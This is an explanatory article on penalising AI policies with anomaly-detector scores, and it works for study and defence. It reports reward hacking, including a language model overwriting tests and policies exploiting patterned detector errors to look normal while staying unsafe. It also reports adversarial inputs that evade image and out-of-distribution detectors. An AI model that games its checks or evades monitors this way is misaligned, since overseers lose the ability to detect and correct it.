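# Training AI policies against anomaly detectors: when looking normal replaces being safe

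## What an anomaly score measures, and what changes when a policy is trained on it

An anomaly detector models normal behaviour and gives a high score to whatever departs from it. Banks run such detectors on card payments, and network administrators run them on login attempts. The detectors model normal behaviour because examples of it are plentiful, whereas anomalies are too rare and varied for anyone to supply a full set of examples (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, 2020). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that detectors around AI systems could similarly warn human operators of a hazard, or switch the system into a fail-safe mode. The paper called for detectors that miss little and seldom raise false alarms, because too many false alarms wear operators out.

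Developers who have a detector of odd behaviour can subtract its score from the reward of the system they are training, and the system should learn to behave less oddly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) suggested this use in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, but warned that the detector must be adversarially robust because the AI system optimises against it during training. An adversarially robust detector keeps working on inputs that an optimiser has selected to defeat it. Whether training makes the system safer or only makes it look normal depends on what the score measures.

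### Policies and rewards

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an AI system chooses its actions or outputs. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a reward function scores the result numerically, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal version. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the world. Its return on one run is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to raise the average return. The policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits again counting for less. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the matching reward and adding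 the results also gives the average return.

The reward in an algorithm is rarely what its designers want. Pan and colleagues give the example of a recommender system meant to serve its users' well-being. Well-being is the true reward, but it is hard to measure, so engineers reward a proxy such as clicks or watch time. A system that collects clicks while leaving its users worse off is reward hacking. An anomaly detector is appealing because it can look for trouble without a formula for the true reward, by measuring how far a policy is from a trusted one. Pan and colleagues describe a trusted policy as one that people have verified to earn an acceptable, though not maximal, reward.

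### The score

The usual anomaly score is

s(x) = −log p(f(x)).

Here x is a piece of behaviour, such as a single action, a delivery run or a paragraph of text. The function f reduces x to features, which are the measurements the detector uses. Engineers fit the model p to trusted data, and it gives the probability of those features under normal behaviour. The negative logarithm gives less probable behaviour a higher score. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37%, and a score of 5 to about 0.7%. Behaviour is in-distribution when its score is low, so the term has meaning only for a specified set of trusted data and features.

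The choice of f deserves the most suspicion of any in the formula. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog can be closer in pixel values to a cat with similar fur than cats of other breeds are. A detector that compares pixels would classify the dog as normal. Features learned by a neural network may do better, but they compress the input, which can create blind spots.

A better model of p does not remove the difficulty. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume a detector that has the exact probability density of the data. They then rewrite the data in new coordinates using a reversible map, which loses no information. The map stretches some regions and squeezes others, so the density at each point becomes the old density divided by the local stretch. Under a suitable map, the new densities can rank the points in any order, including backwards.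 Another map spreads the data evenly, so that every point receives the same score. Low density therefore counts as "abnormal" only under some prior view about which measurements matter. Real features make the problem worse because, unlike these maps, they usually discard information.

An engineer turns the score into an alarm by choosing a threshold, often the level that only a small share of trusted data exceeds. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means that every bad case scores above every good one. All these figures apply only to the cases tested,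 so a true positive rate of 95% means that the detector caught 95% of the bad cases in the test. Training a policy on the detector's score changes which bad cases occur, and the detector may no longer catch 95% of them.

A related quantity, the KL divergence, compares whole policies. The KL divergence from a policy π to a trusted policy π₀ is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over what π does, measured in nats. Suppose the trusted policy turns left nine times in ten and right once, while a new policy turns each way half the time. The divergence from the new policy to the trusted one is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The KL divergence is zero only when the two policies behave identically.

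For discrete features, a policy's average anomaly score equals the KL divergence from its feature distribution to the trusted one, plus the entropy of its features, which measures how varied they are. A penalty on KL divergence is therefore smallest when the policy reproduces the full spread of trusted behaviour, whereas a penalty on the average score is smallest when the policy always does the most common thing. The choice of features affects both penalties. KL divergence over features can never exceed KL divergence over the full behaviour, so a coarse feature map f can only make two policies look more alike than they are.

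### Detectors of a particular misbehaviour

A misbehaviour detector looks for one kind of bad behaviour, which its makers specify with labelled examples or written instructions. Ruff and colleagues place such detectors outside anomaly detection in the strict sense, because an anomaly is anything that is not normal, whereas a task with labelled examples representing both good and bad cases is ordinary classification. Much of the evidence about language models concerns misbehaviour detectors. Some are probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, and others are judges, which are language models that score another model's output.

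A misbehaviour detector can miss bad behaviour unlike its examples, which an anomaly detector might catch because it is strange. An anomaly detector misses bad behaviour that resembles the trusted data. It also gives high scores to harmless novelty, so penalising those scores discourages some good ideas along with the bad ones. However, a policy trained against either kind of detector can learn to lower the detector's score. Results about probes and judges therefore apply to anomaly detectors to the extent that they depend on the policy learning to do this. They are weaker evidence of how often the behaviour an anomaly detector fails to flag is dangerous.

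### Where a detector can sit

A detector puts the least pressure on policies to look normal when it is kept out of training. Operators can use it to monitor a finished system, or developers can test each finished policy and discard those that fail. If a training method yields a safe policy 30% of the time, and a test passes 90% of safe policies and 20% of unsafe ones, then out of 100 policies, 27 safe and 14 unsafe ones pass. A policy that passes therefore has about a 66% chance of being safe. This calculation holds because the test did not influence how the policies were trained. If the same test is added to the reward, the 20% is no longer fixed, because training then favours whichever unsafe policies pass. Developers who test, adjust their method and test again reintroduce some of this pressure, though much more slowly.

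The most familiar way to use an anomaly detector in training is to subtract a penalty for high scores from the reward. The policy's updates then depend on how the detector scores each output. Developers can also use the detector as a filter, removing flagged outputs from the training data so that the policy learns nothing from them. Filtering is not neutral, because misbehaviour that the filter misses still receives its full reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried both penalties and screening with misbehaviour detectors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

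Developers may instead give the detector's verdict to the people who label data. A reward model learns from the labels and the policy learns from the reward model, so the detector's mistakes reach the policy indirectly. The most direct method is to include the detector's score in the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm reduces. The algorithm can then differentiate through the detector to compute which small change to the network would lower the score fastest, whereas with a penalty in the reward it must rely on trial and error. Wong and colleagues cite earlier experiments of both types, in which models' internal representations changed in ways that evaded a probe.

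### The penalised objective

For a detector in the reward, training seeks the policy that maximises

E[R(x)] − λE[s(x)],

where E is the average over the policy's behaviour, R is the proxy reward, and λ, which is zero or more, sets how much reward one unit of anomaly costs. Averages add, so the expression equals E[R(x) − λs(x)]. The penalty has produced a new reward function, R − λs, and the algorithm has no separate place in it for safety. It raises the total by whatever route is available. The designers hope that R − λs tracks the true reward better than R did, and often it will. It is a proxy all the same.

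Economists noticed the problem with proxies first. In 1975 Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin and its popularisation by Marilyn Strathern. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate Goodhart's law with exams, where marks correlate with knowledge until students have strong enough reasons to raise their marks by other means.

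Optimising an imperfect proxy more strongly tends to reduce the true reward eventually, but not always. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on such proxies in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with increasingly strong optimisation. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is a poor guide to how often the reversal would happen elsewhere. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* reviews other formal work, which finds that the outcome depends on how often extreme values of the goal occur relative to extreme gaps between the goal and the proxy.

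*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, drawing on *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The proxy may correlate only loosely with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. It may correlate with the goal without causing it, so that raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Other agents may game the proxy. In the fourth mechanism, extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the correlation held. The essay notes that typical outputs avoid this last problem. This is roughly the argument for an anomaly penalty, since penalising untypical outputs keeps the system where the proxy can be trusted. But the detector's features determine which outputs count as typical.

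### A warehouse robot

In an invented example, a warehouse trains a robot to deliver parcels and rewards it for fast delivery. The trusted data are logs of careful driving, and the detector uses two features, the robot's top speed on a run and the aisle it used. The robot can drive carefully, at normal speed in the usual aisle, stopping for people. It can drive recklessly fast. It can also push through, keeping to normal speed and the usual aisle but not waiting for people to get out of the way.

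| Behaviour | Reward | Score from speed and aisle | Total at λ = 0.2 | Score with distance to people added | Total at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driving | 1.0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reckless speed | 1.6 | 5 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Pushing through | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.6 |

With no penalty, reckless speed earns the most, 1.6. At λ = 0.2 it earns only 0.6, and pushing through earns the most, 1.2. The anomaly score falls from 5 to 1, the same as for careful driving, so an engineer watching it might reasonably conclude that the penalty had worked. A larger λ would not help. Careful driving earns 1.0 − λ and pushing through earns 1.4 − λ, so pushing through stays ahead by 0.4 for every λ.

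The warehouse may be better off with the penalty if reckless speed would have hurt more people than pushing through does. The penalty stopped the speeding, which earned the most reward but which anyone on the floor would have noticed. Pushing through already earned more reward than careful driving before the penalty was added, so the robot still does it, and this could continue unnoticed for months.

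If the engineers now add the robot's distance to the nearest person as a feature, pushing through and careful driving no longer share a category. Pushing through is rare in the trusted logs, so it scores 4. Careful driving's score rises slightly, from 1 to about 1.05, which the table rounds to 1. At λ = 0.2, careful driving wins with 0.8 against 0.6 for each alternative. The size of λ now matters too, because reckless speed still wins when λ is below about 0.15.

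### When the penalty misleads

In general, an unsafe act scores higher than a safe one under the penalty when its extra reward exceeds λ times its extra anomaly score. The penalty can lead a policy to settle on undetected unsafe acts only if those acts earn more reward than safe ones, the policy finds them during training, and the detector's features don't capture what makes them unsafe.

If near misses triggered long safety stops, so that pushing through earned only 0.9, its total at λ = 0.2 would be 0.7 even with the original two features. Careful driving would then have the higher total, 0.8. The detector would still have the same blind spot, but it would cause no harm.

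Or suppose the robot never tried passing a person without stopping. Training would then compare only careful driving with reckless speed, and the penalty would make careful driving the better choice, 0.8 against 0.6. This protection is the least reassuring because it depends on the limits of the search. Pan and colleagues found in simulators that larger policies sometimes exploited a faulty reward where smaller ones had not. In the warehouse, the search is easy anyway, because each small reduction in the robot's waiting time slightly increases its reward and leaves its anomaly score unchanged.

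The remaining protection is a feature that reflects the danger, as distance to people did, but a feature that reflects it only weakly may not be enough. Pushing through gains 0.4 in reward, so if a new feature raised its score by only 0.1, λ would have to exceed 4 to deter it. At that level, the penalty for small, harmless variations in driving would outweigh the reward for delivering anything. Karwowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy can turn out arbitrarily badly if the proxy omits some of the features relevant to the true reward.

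### Blind features and mistaken detectors

The robot's first detector measured top speed and aisle correctly, but both were the same for careful driving and pushing through. When f gives two behaviours identical features, every possible p gives them identical scores, so neither more trusted data nor a larger model would have separated them. A detector with adequate features can still score some cases wrongly because it had too little data or its model fitted the data badly. Better data or retraining can fix that.

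The damage that errors of this second sort do under training depends on their pattern. Suppose the warehouse detector has its distance feature but fails at random on one run in ten, scoring pushing through as 1 instead of 4. The average score is then 3.7 and the total at λ = 0.2 is 0.66, still below the 0.8 for careful driving. If the detector instead fails every time at one junction, where a shelf blocks the sensor, and nowhere else, pushing through is worth 1.2 there, and the robot can learn to do it only at that junction. If the junction accounts for a tenth of all runs, both detectors have the same accuracy on a test before training.

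Wong and colleagues found this contrast when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They simulated detectors by flipping some of the correct labels at random, so the errors had no pattern to exploit. With 90% of labels right, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, so the model had little reason to cheat. The simulated detectors, at 90% and even at 70% accuracy, did as well as or better than real probes and judges that had equal or higher accuracy before training but whose errors had a pattern the model learned.

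When an anomaly detector fails to distinguish an unsafe act from its safe counterpart, either its features lack the necessary information or the detector fails to use it. In principle, training the best available classifier on those features alone, with labelled examples of both acts, can show which. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the features probably lack the information. If it separates the cases, the information was there and the detector failed to use it. The check is less conclusive when the features are the policy's own internal activations, as with probes, because further training can change the features along with the behaviour.

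## Image and intrusion detectors facing inputs chosen to pass them

A search can find a detector's errors when they have a pattern. In the oldest experiments on this, researchers deliberately altered pictures until an image classifier mislabelled them and the detector guarding it raised no alarm. The researchers weren't training a policy, but they tested the same detectors on ordinary data and on data optimised against them, and good results on ordinary data were a poor predictor of results on the optimised data.

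### Adversarial examples and ten detectors

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles a natural one but that a classifier mislabels. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as 3,072 numbers. A search can shift each number slightly in the direction that most changes the network's output, and together these shifts can change the label while the picture looks the same to a person. Examples made to fool one network often fool another trained on different data, so an attacker doesn't need the target network itself. Early attempts to make classifiers label such pictures correctly mostly failed, and researchers turned to detecting them instead.

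Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but does not have the detector or its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the detector's parameters. None of the ten withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge, though some made the attack harder.

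Three of the ten detectors were neural networks trained on labelled examples of attacks, much like the misbehaviour detectors now used on language models. Two of these caught about 98% of adversarial handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. Attacks designed to evade them succeeded every time, and had to alter the digits only about 10% more than attacks that faced no detector. Carlini and Wagner found this type of detector the least effective of those they tested.

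Another three detectors relied on principal component analysis, which describes an image as a weighted sum of standard patterns. Adversarial digits put unusual weight on the least important patterns, which seemed a useful way to detect them. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the dataset, in which the border pixels of natural digits are almost always exactly zero. The attacks had made those pixels slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

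The best of the remaining detectors switched off random parts of the classifier and checked whether its answer stayed the same. It caught 95% of adversarial photographs from an attacker unaware of the detector. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector got past it 98% of the time, but had to alter the photographs about five times as much. The changes were still too small for a person to notice.

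### A density score in feature space

One of the ten detectors used the standard anomaly score, −log p(f(x)). The features f(x) were the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer, which tend to reflect what an image shows more than its individual pixels. The model p was a kernel density estimate, which is higher where more training images of the same class are nearby in feature space. The detector flagged any image whose density fell below a threshold.

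On handwritten digits, this detector caught adversarial examples from an attacker who was unaware of it. With perfect knowledge of the detector, Carlini and Wagner produced digits that it did not flag. But they had to alter the images more, raising the average straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values from 2.05 to 3.81, a size at which people begin to notice something wrong. Keeping the detector's data secret would have added little protection, because the attack worked equally well for an attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender.

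The detector failed on the photographs before anyone tried to evade it. The attack was designed only to cause a wrong label, but in 80% of cases the adversarial photograph had a higher density than the natural one it came from, meaning that it scored as more typical.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

Out-of-distribution detectors are anomaly detectors that use a classifier's training images as their trusted data. They are meant to flag kinds of images the classifier never learned, such as a cat shown to a traffic-sign classifier. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how much features normally vary within a class. If the features in each class follow a bell curve, the squared distance is 2 × −log p for that class, plus a constant.

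In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested this score with a large image network. The trusted pictures came from CIFAR-100 and the anomalies from CIFAR-10. The task is hard because both collections contain small photographs of everyday things. People reach an AUROC of about 96%, and the detector reached 97.98%. Fort then altered 128 of the anomalies, changing no colour value by more than 1/255 of its range, and the AUROC fell to 41.33%. A figure below 50% means the altered anomalies tended to score as more normal than the trusted pictures. The score of one aeroplane picture fell from about 2,800 to about 600, below the typical trusted picture's score of about 1,000.

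A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the picture's distance from the centre of all the trusted data. It fell only from 97.11% to 71.84%. Averaging the scores of several detectors also helped. So design matters a good deal, even among detectors that look equally accurate in an ordinary test.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, allowed changes eight times as large and altered the trusted pictures as well as the anomalies. Almost every detector then did worse than guessing. This test is harsher than training a policy would be, since that training wouldn't make the trusted data look anomalous. When only the anomalies were altered, a Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 99.5% to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

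The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on altered pictures so that it learns to handle them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, reported large gains from this against changes of 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the same method, combined with a standard confidence score, against changes of 8/255. It scored 53.8%, even though they had trained it on changes of that size. Their own adversarially trained detector, ATD, scored 86.2% when only the anomalies were altered and 69.3% when both kinds of picture were.

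Progress since then has been modest. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, improved on ATD's AUROC by about 7 points on CIFAR-10, averaged over five attacks and one test without an attack. The adversarially trained detector in *RODEO* (2025) averaged 87.4% on ordinary CIFAR-10 anomalies and about 70% under strong attack.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so other researchers look for defences they can add to a trained network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score 25 noisy copies of each picture and combine the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Under strong attack, their method, ROSS, raised one detector's AUROC from 17.9% to 58.8%. In a version built on another score, a small amount of noise gave an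 AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered anomalies but 18.9% under strong attack. A large amount gave 58.8% and 50.5%, which is steadier but little better than chance.

| Detector | Tested by | Largest change to a colour value | AUROC, unaltered anomalies | AUROC, altered anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Fort | 1/255 | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Fort | 1/255 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
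| Mahalanobis distance | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 8/255 | 99.5% | 49.5% |
| ATD (adversarial training) | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 8/255 | 94.3% | 86.2% |
| ROSS (added noise) | Stoica and colleagues | 8/255 | 86.6% | 58.8% |

The studies used different anomalies, so results are best compared within a row rather than between rows. New detectors still fail against inputs chosen to pass them. *TriScore* (2026) proposes a detector and reports that an attack tuned to it left 86% to 99% of images both misclassified and undetected, depending on the network.

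In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) ran the experiment closest to a penalised reward. Borji distorted photographs until people could hardly recognise them, while the classifier still gave the original label with full confidence. Only five people took part, and they correctly named about 8% of the most distorted pictures. A Mahalanobis detector, set to flag 5% of clean pictures, flagged every distorted one. Borji then penalised the anomaly score in the search objective, as R − λs does for a policy. Detection fell to 0%, below the 5% rate for clean pictures, though the pictures were just as distorted and the classifier kept the original label at least 99% of the time. A second detector, which Borji fitted to separate data and never attacked, also flagged none.

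When Borji put much more weight on the score, however, the pictures still passed the detector but the classifier kept the label on at most 16% of them. A heavy penalty can therefore make the search fail when looking normal conflicts with the goal, but it gives no such protection where the two don't conflict, as when the warehouse robot pushed through.

Some anomalies pass a detector even when nobody has searched for inputs that fool it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a test built from pictures already in a standard image collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures, the best of 21 detectors still accepted 64.4% of the anomalies.

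### A detector designed for an opponent

Network defenders have long assumed that intruders will adapt. In *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020) built that assumption into the detector by treating detection as a game. The defender first chooses a detector, which assigns each event a probability of inspection. The attacker then studies the detector and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The defender tries to minimize that reward while inspecting no more than a fixed share of innocent events, 5% in the experiments.

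The solution is simple if the defender can observe the attacker's action directly. Suppose an action earns the attacker R when it goes undetected, and the detector inspects it with probability c. The attacker then expects (1 − c)R. To hold this to some value V for every action, the defender sets

c = max(1 − V/R, 0).

With V = 50, the detector inspects an action worth 100 half the time and an action worth 200 three-quarters of the time, and ignores anything worth less than 50. A lower V means more inspections and more false alarms, so the defender picks the lowest V that the 5% limit allows. An ordinary anomaly detector inspects events because they are rare, while this one's inspections also depend on how much an attacker would gain from them.

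Petrova and colleagues mainly studied a harder case, in which the attacker's traffic mixes with a legitimate user's and the defender observes only the total. They trained a neural network detector by repeatedly estimating the attacker's best action against it and adjusting it in response, while keeping false alarms near the limit. They tested it on 20,000 real queries to the domain name system, the internet's address book, which intruders can use to smuggle out stolen data. The detector used three features of the queries, and the attacker's reward was the product of two of them, total length and total entropy (a measure of how random the text looks).

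The attacker's best action had an expected reward of 58.75 against the trained detector and between 85.83 and 131.00 against four standard anomaly detectors. The trained detector cut the attacker's expected gain by about a third compared with the best standard one. The best action against it was worth 146.69 if undetected, so it still evaded detection about 40% of the time.

The result assumes that the attacker's reward is a function of features the detector measures, so a larger theft has to change those features. This assumption often fails in AI training. The warehouse robot's first detector recorded nothing about whether the robot waited for people, so no choice of inspection probabilities could have singled out the times it pushed through them.

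Developers have one advantage over Petrova and colleagues' defender because they know exactly what reward each output earned. They could inspect highly rewarded outputs more often, even ones that look ordinary. But good work also earns high reward, so many of those inspections would find nothing wrong.

### How far a training process resembles an attacker

In the image experiments, an altered aeroplane is still an aeroplane, so the only way to lower its anomaly score is to exploit the detector's errors. A policy trained with a penalty on its anomaly score can also lower that score by behaving safely. This is the main reason to expect less evasion in training than in these experiments, at least where safe behaviour earns about as much reward as unsafe behaviour.

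An attacker tailors each picture separately, whereas training has to find one policy that works across many situations. A weakness that requires a different, delicate adjustment for every input may be too hard for a policy to learn. A weakness like the warehouse detector's blocked junction is easy to learn, and the policy can then exploit it on every run without further searching. Developers also score every output with the detector itself throughout training, while an outside attacker may have only an imitation of it.

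Most of these attacks used gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the score. Training gets gradients through the detector only if the score is part of the loss. If the score is a penalty in the reward, training has to search without those gradients, which is slower. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a search can still fool detectors. A network generated realistic pictures of house numbers, which the detectors were supposed to flag, and the search used only the detectors' scores to find the pictures rated most normal. Six detectors had AUROCs above 99% on ordinary house numbers, but between 17% and 89% on the pictures the search found. Language models have also learned a detector's errors from reward alone, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B.

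Yoon and colleagues' search could also make large changes, provided that the result still looked like a house number, whereas most image attackers are allowed to change each pixel only slightly. A policy can likewise make large changes to its plan, timing or wording, as long as it still earns reward. But a policy usually can't set the detector's inputs directly. An image attacker controls thousands of numbers individually, while a robot can change its logged speed only by driving at a different speed. Tiny, meaningless adjustments are therefore less dangerous with a few physical measurements than with pixels, but blind features are just as dangerous.

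Inputs can evade a detector without any intent to do so. The algorithms that altered the pictures had no intentions, and on CIFAR-10 the density detector failed against an attack that did not take it into account. A human attacker, however, can work out why an attack is failing. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the detector that randomly switched off parts of the network left 60% of the pictures detected. After they found out why the search had difficulty and redesigned it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A training algorithm does not redesign itself in this way, so a detector that only makes the search difficult may hold up better in training than against a determined researcher. But when a policy stops improving, developers often adjust the training until the reward rises again, and they may unknowingly help the policy past the detector.

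## Traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators: penalising distance from a trusted policy

Researchers have used simulators of traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing to study whether penalising unusual behaviour makes a policy better or only makes it look normal. They train policies on a proxy reward but can also compute the true reward, so they can check whether a policy that stays close to normal behaviour scores well on the true reward.

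### The simulators and their proxies

Pan and colleagues collected the three simulators, along with an Atari game, to study reward hacking. In the traffic simulator, a learned policy drives a few cars among many that follow a standard model of human driving. The policy sets the acceleration of each of its cars based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. In one scenario, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Average speed rose when nobody merged because highway cars far outnumber ramp cars. The people on the ramp stayed there indefinitely.

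The epidemic simulator models COVID-19 in a population resembling that of Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and it can raise, lower or maintain restrictions on a five-stage scale. The true reward covers public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, while the proxy omits the political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low but meant strict rules when the public could see little illness. Many epidemiologists might approve of this behaviour, and it counts as reward hacking here only because the true reward includes the political cost.

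In the insulin simulator, which extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, a policy doses a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes, based on the previous four hours of glucose readings and doses. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) made the patient's health the true reward and used a proxy that prioritises saving money on insulin. Pan and colleagues had instead used health risk as the proxy and the patient's expected costs as the true reward, so the two sets of insulin results are not comparable.

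Pan and colleagues studied nine proxies and found that more capable policies earned less true reward on five of them. On four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Engineers extrapolating from smaller networks would have had no warning of the drop, so Pan and colleagues tried anomaly detection.

### Comparing actions with a trusted policy's

For each of five tasks, Pan and colleagues chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behaviour as the trusted policy. They also trained other policies of various sizes. One researcher labelled these as acceptable or problematic according to their true reward and left out the unclear cases. This produced 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. A good detector would give the problematic policies higher anomaly scores without access to the true reward.

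Their detectors run the unknown policy in the simulator and stop at regular intervals. At each stop they take the situation the unknown policy has reached and compare the probabilities P with which it would choose each action there with the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would assign. One measure of the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M is the average of P and Q. Another is the Hellinger distance, which in the version they used is half the sum of (√P − √Q)² over the actions. Suppose the trusted policy turns left nine times in ten, and the unknown policy turns each way half the time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then about 0.10 nats and the Hellinger distance about 0.11. Both are zero when the policies agree. Unlike the KL divergence, neither becomes infinite when one policy takes an action that the other never takes.

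A run yields many such distances, which the detector has to reduce to one score. Pan and colleagues tried the mean and the range (the largest distance minus the smallest). The table gives the AUROC of three detectors. "Wrong weights" means that the proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
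|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed recorded only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost omitted | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did well on the bottleneck task, where a highway narrows from four lanes to one. It was little better than guessing on the task where a car stops on the ramp, and slightly worse than guessing on COVID. The samples are small. The 6 problematic and 7 acceptable COVID policies give 42 pairs to rank, and the detector ranked 19 of them (45.2%) correctly.

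The 52.7% is low given that anyone watching the ramp would notice the stopped car. A likely reason is that these detectors compare actions only in the situations the unknown policy reaches, and don't measure how unusual those situations are. Once a car has been standing on the ramp for a while, the two policies may well choose similar accelerations at each moment. Averaging over the whole run would also dilute a few decisive differences. The range did better than the mean on this task, at 71.4%, and much better on COVID, at 88.1%, which fits that explanation. But it did worse than the mean on the other three tasks, and an engineer without the true reward would not know which to use. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

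Pan and colleagues' warning about adversarial robustness applies once policies are trained against a detector. These detectors missed much of the problem even in finished policies that had never been trained against one.

### What distance from a trusted policy can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a measure of distance, which they chose by asking when a proxy reward can be trusted. Designers usually pick a reward that works within the range of behaviour they consider normal. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as every car is driven the way a person would drive it. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions that a base policy visits, where r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than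 the base policy.

This definition depends heavily on the base policy. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward over runs of their learned merging policies. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clearly positive correlation when the base policy was an imitation of human driving. Their other base policies imitated a standard insulin controller and a mixture of real and invented government strategies for COVID. The definition does not limit how far the two rewards diverge in situations that the base policy never reaches.

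The main theorem says how much true reward a new policy must gain, given its gain in proxy reward and its distance from the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the base policy's average, in units of the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. If μ(x) is the new policy's frequency for a state-action pair x, and μ₀(x) is the base policy's, then

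χ² = Σ (μ(x) − μ₀(x))² / μ₀(x).

Dividing by μ₀(x) heavily penalises a new policy for doing often what the base policy does rarely. Suppose the new policy spends 10% of its time on something the base policy does 1% of the time, and is otherwise the same. The χ² divergence is about 0.8 and the KL divergence about 0.14 nats. If the base policy does it only 0.1% of the time, χ² rises about twelvefold, to 9.8, while KL rises only to 0.37. If the base policy never does it, both are infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

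The proof starts by putting both rewards into the units above and subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. This leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, whose variance under the base policy is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy's occupancy measure to the new one changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The leftover part can therefore supply at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain. Any gain above that must come from the true reward, and dividing it by r converts it into units of true reward.

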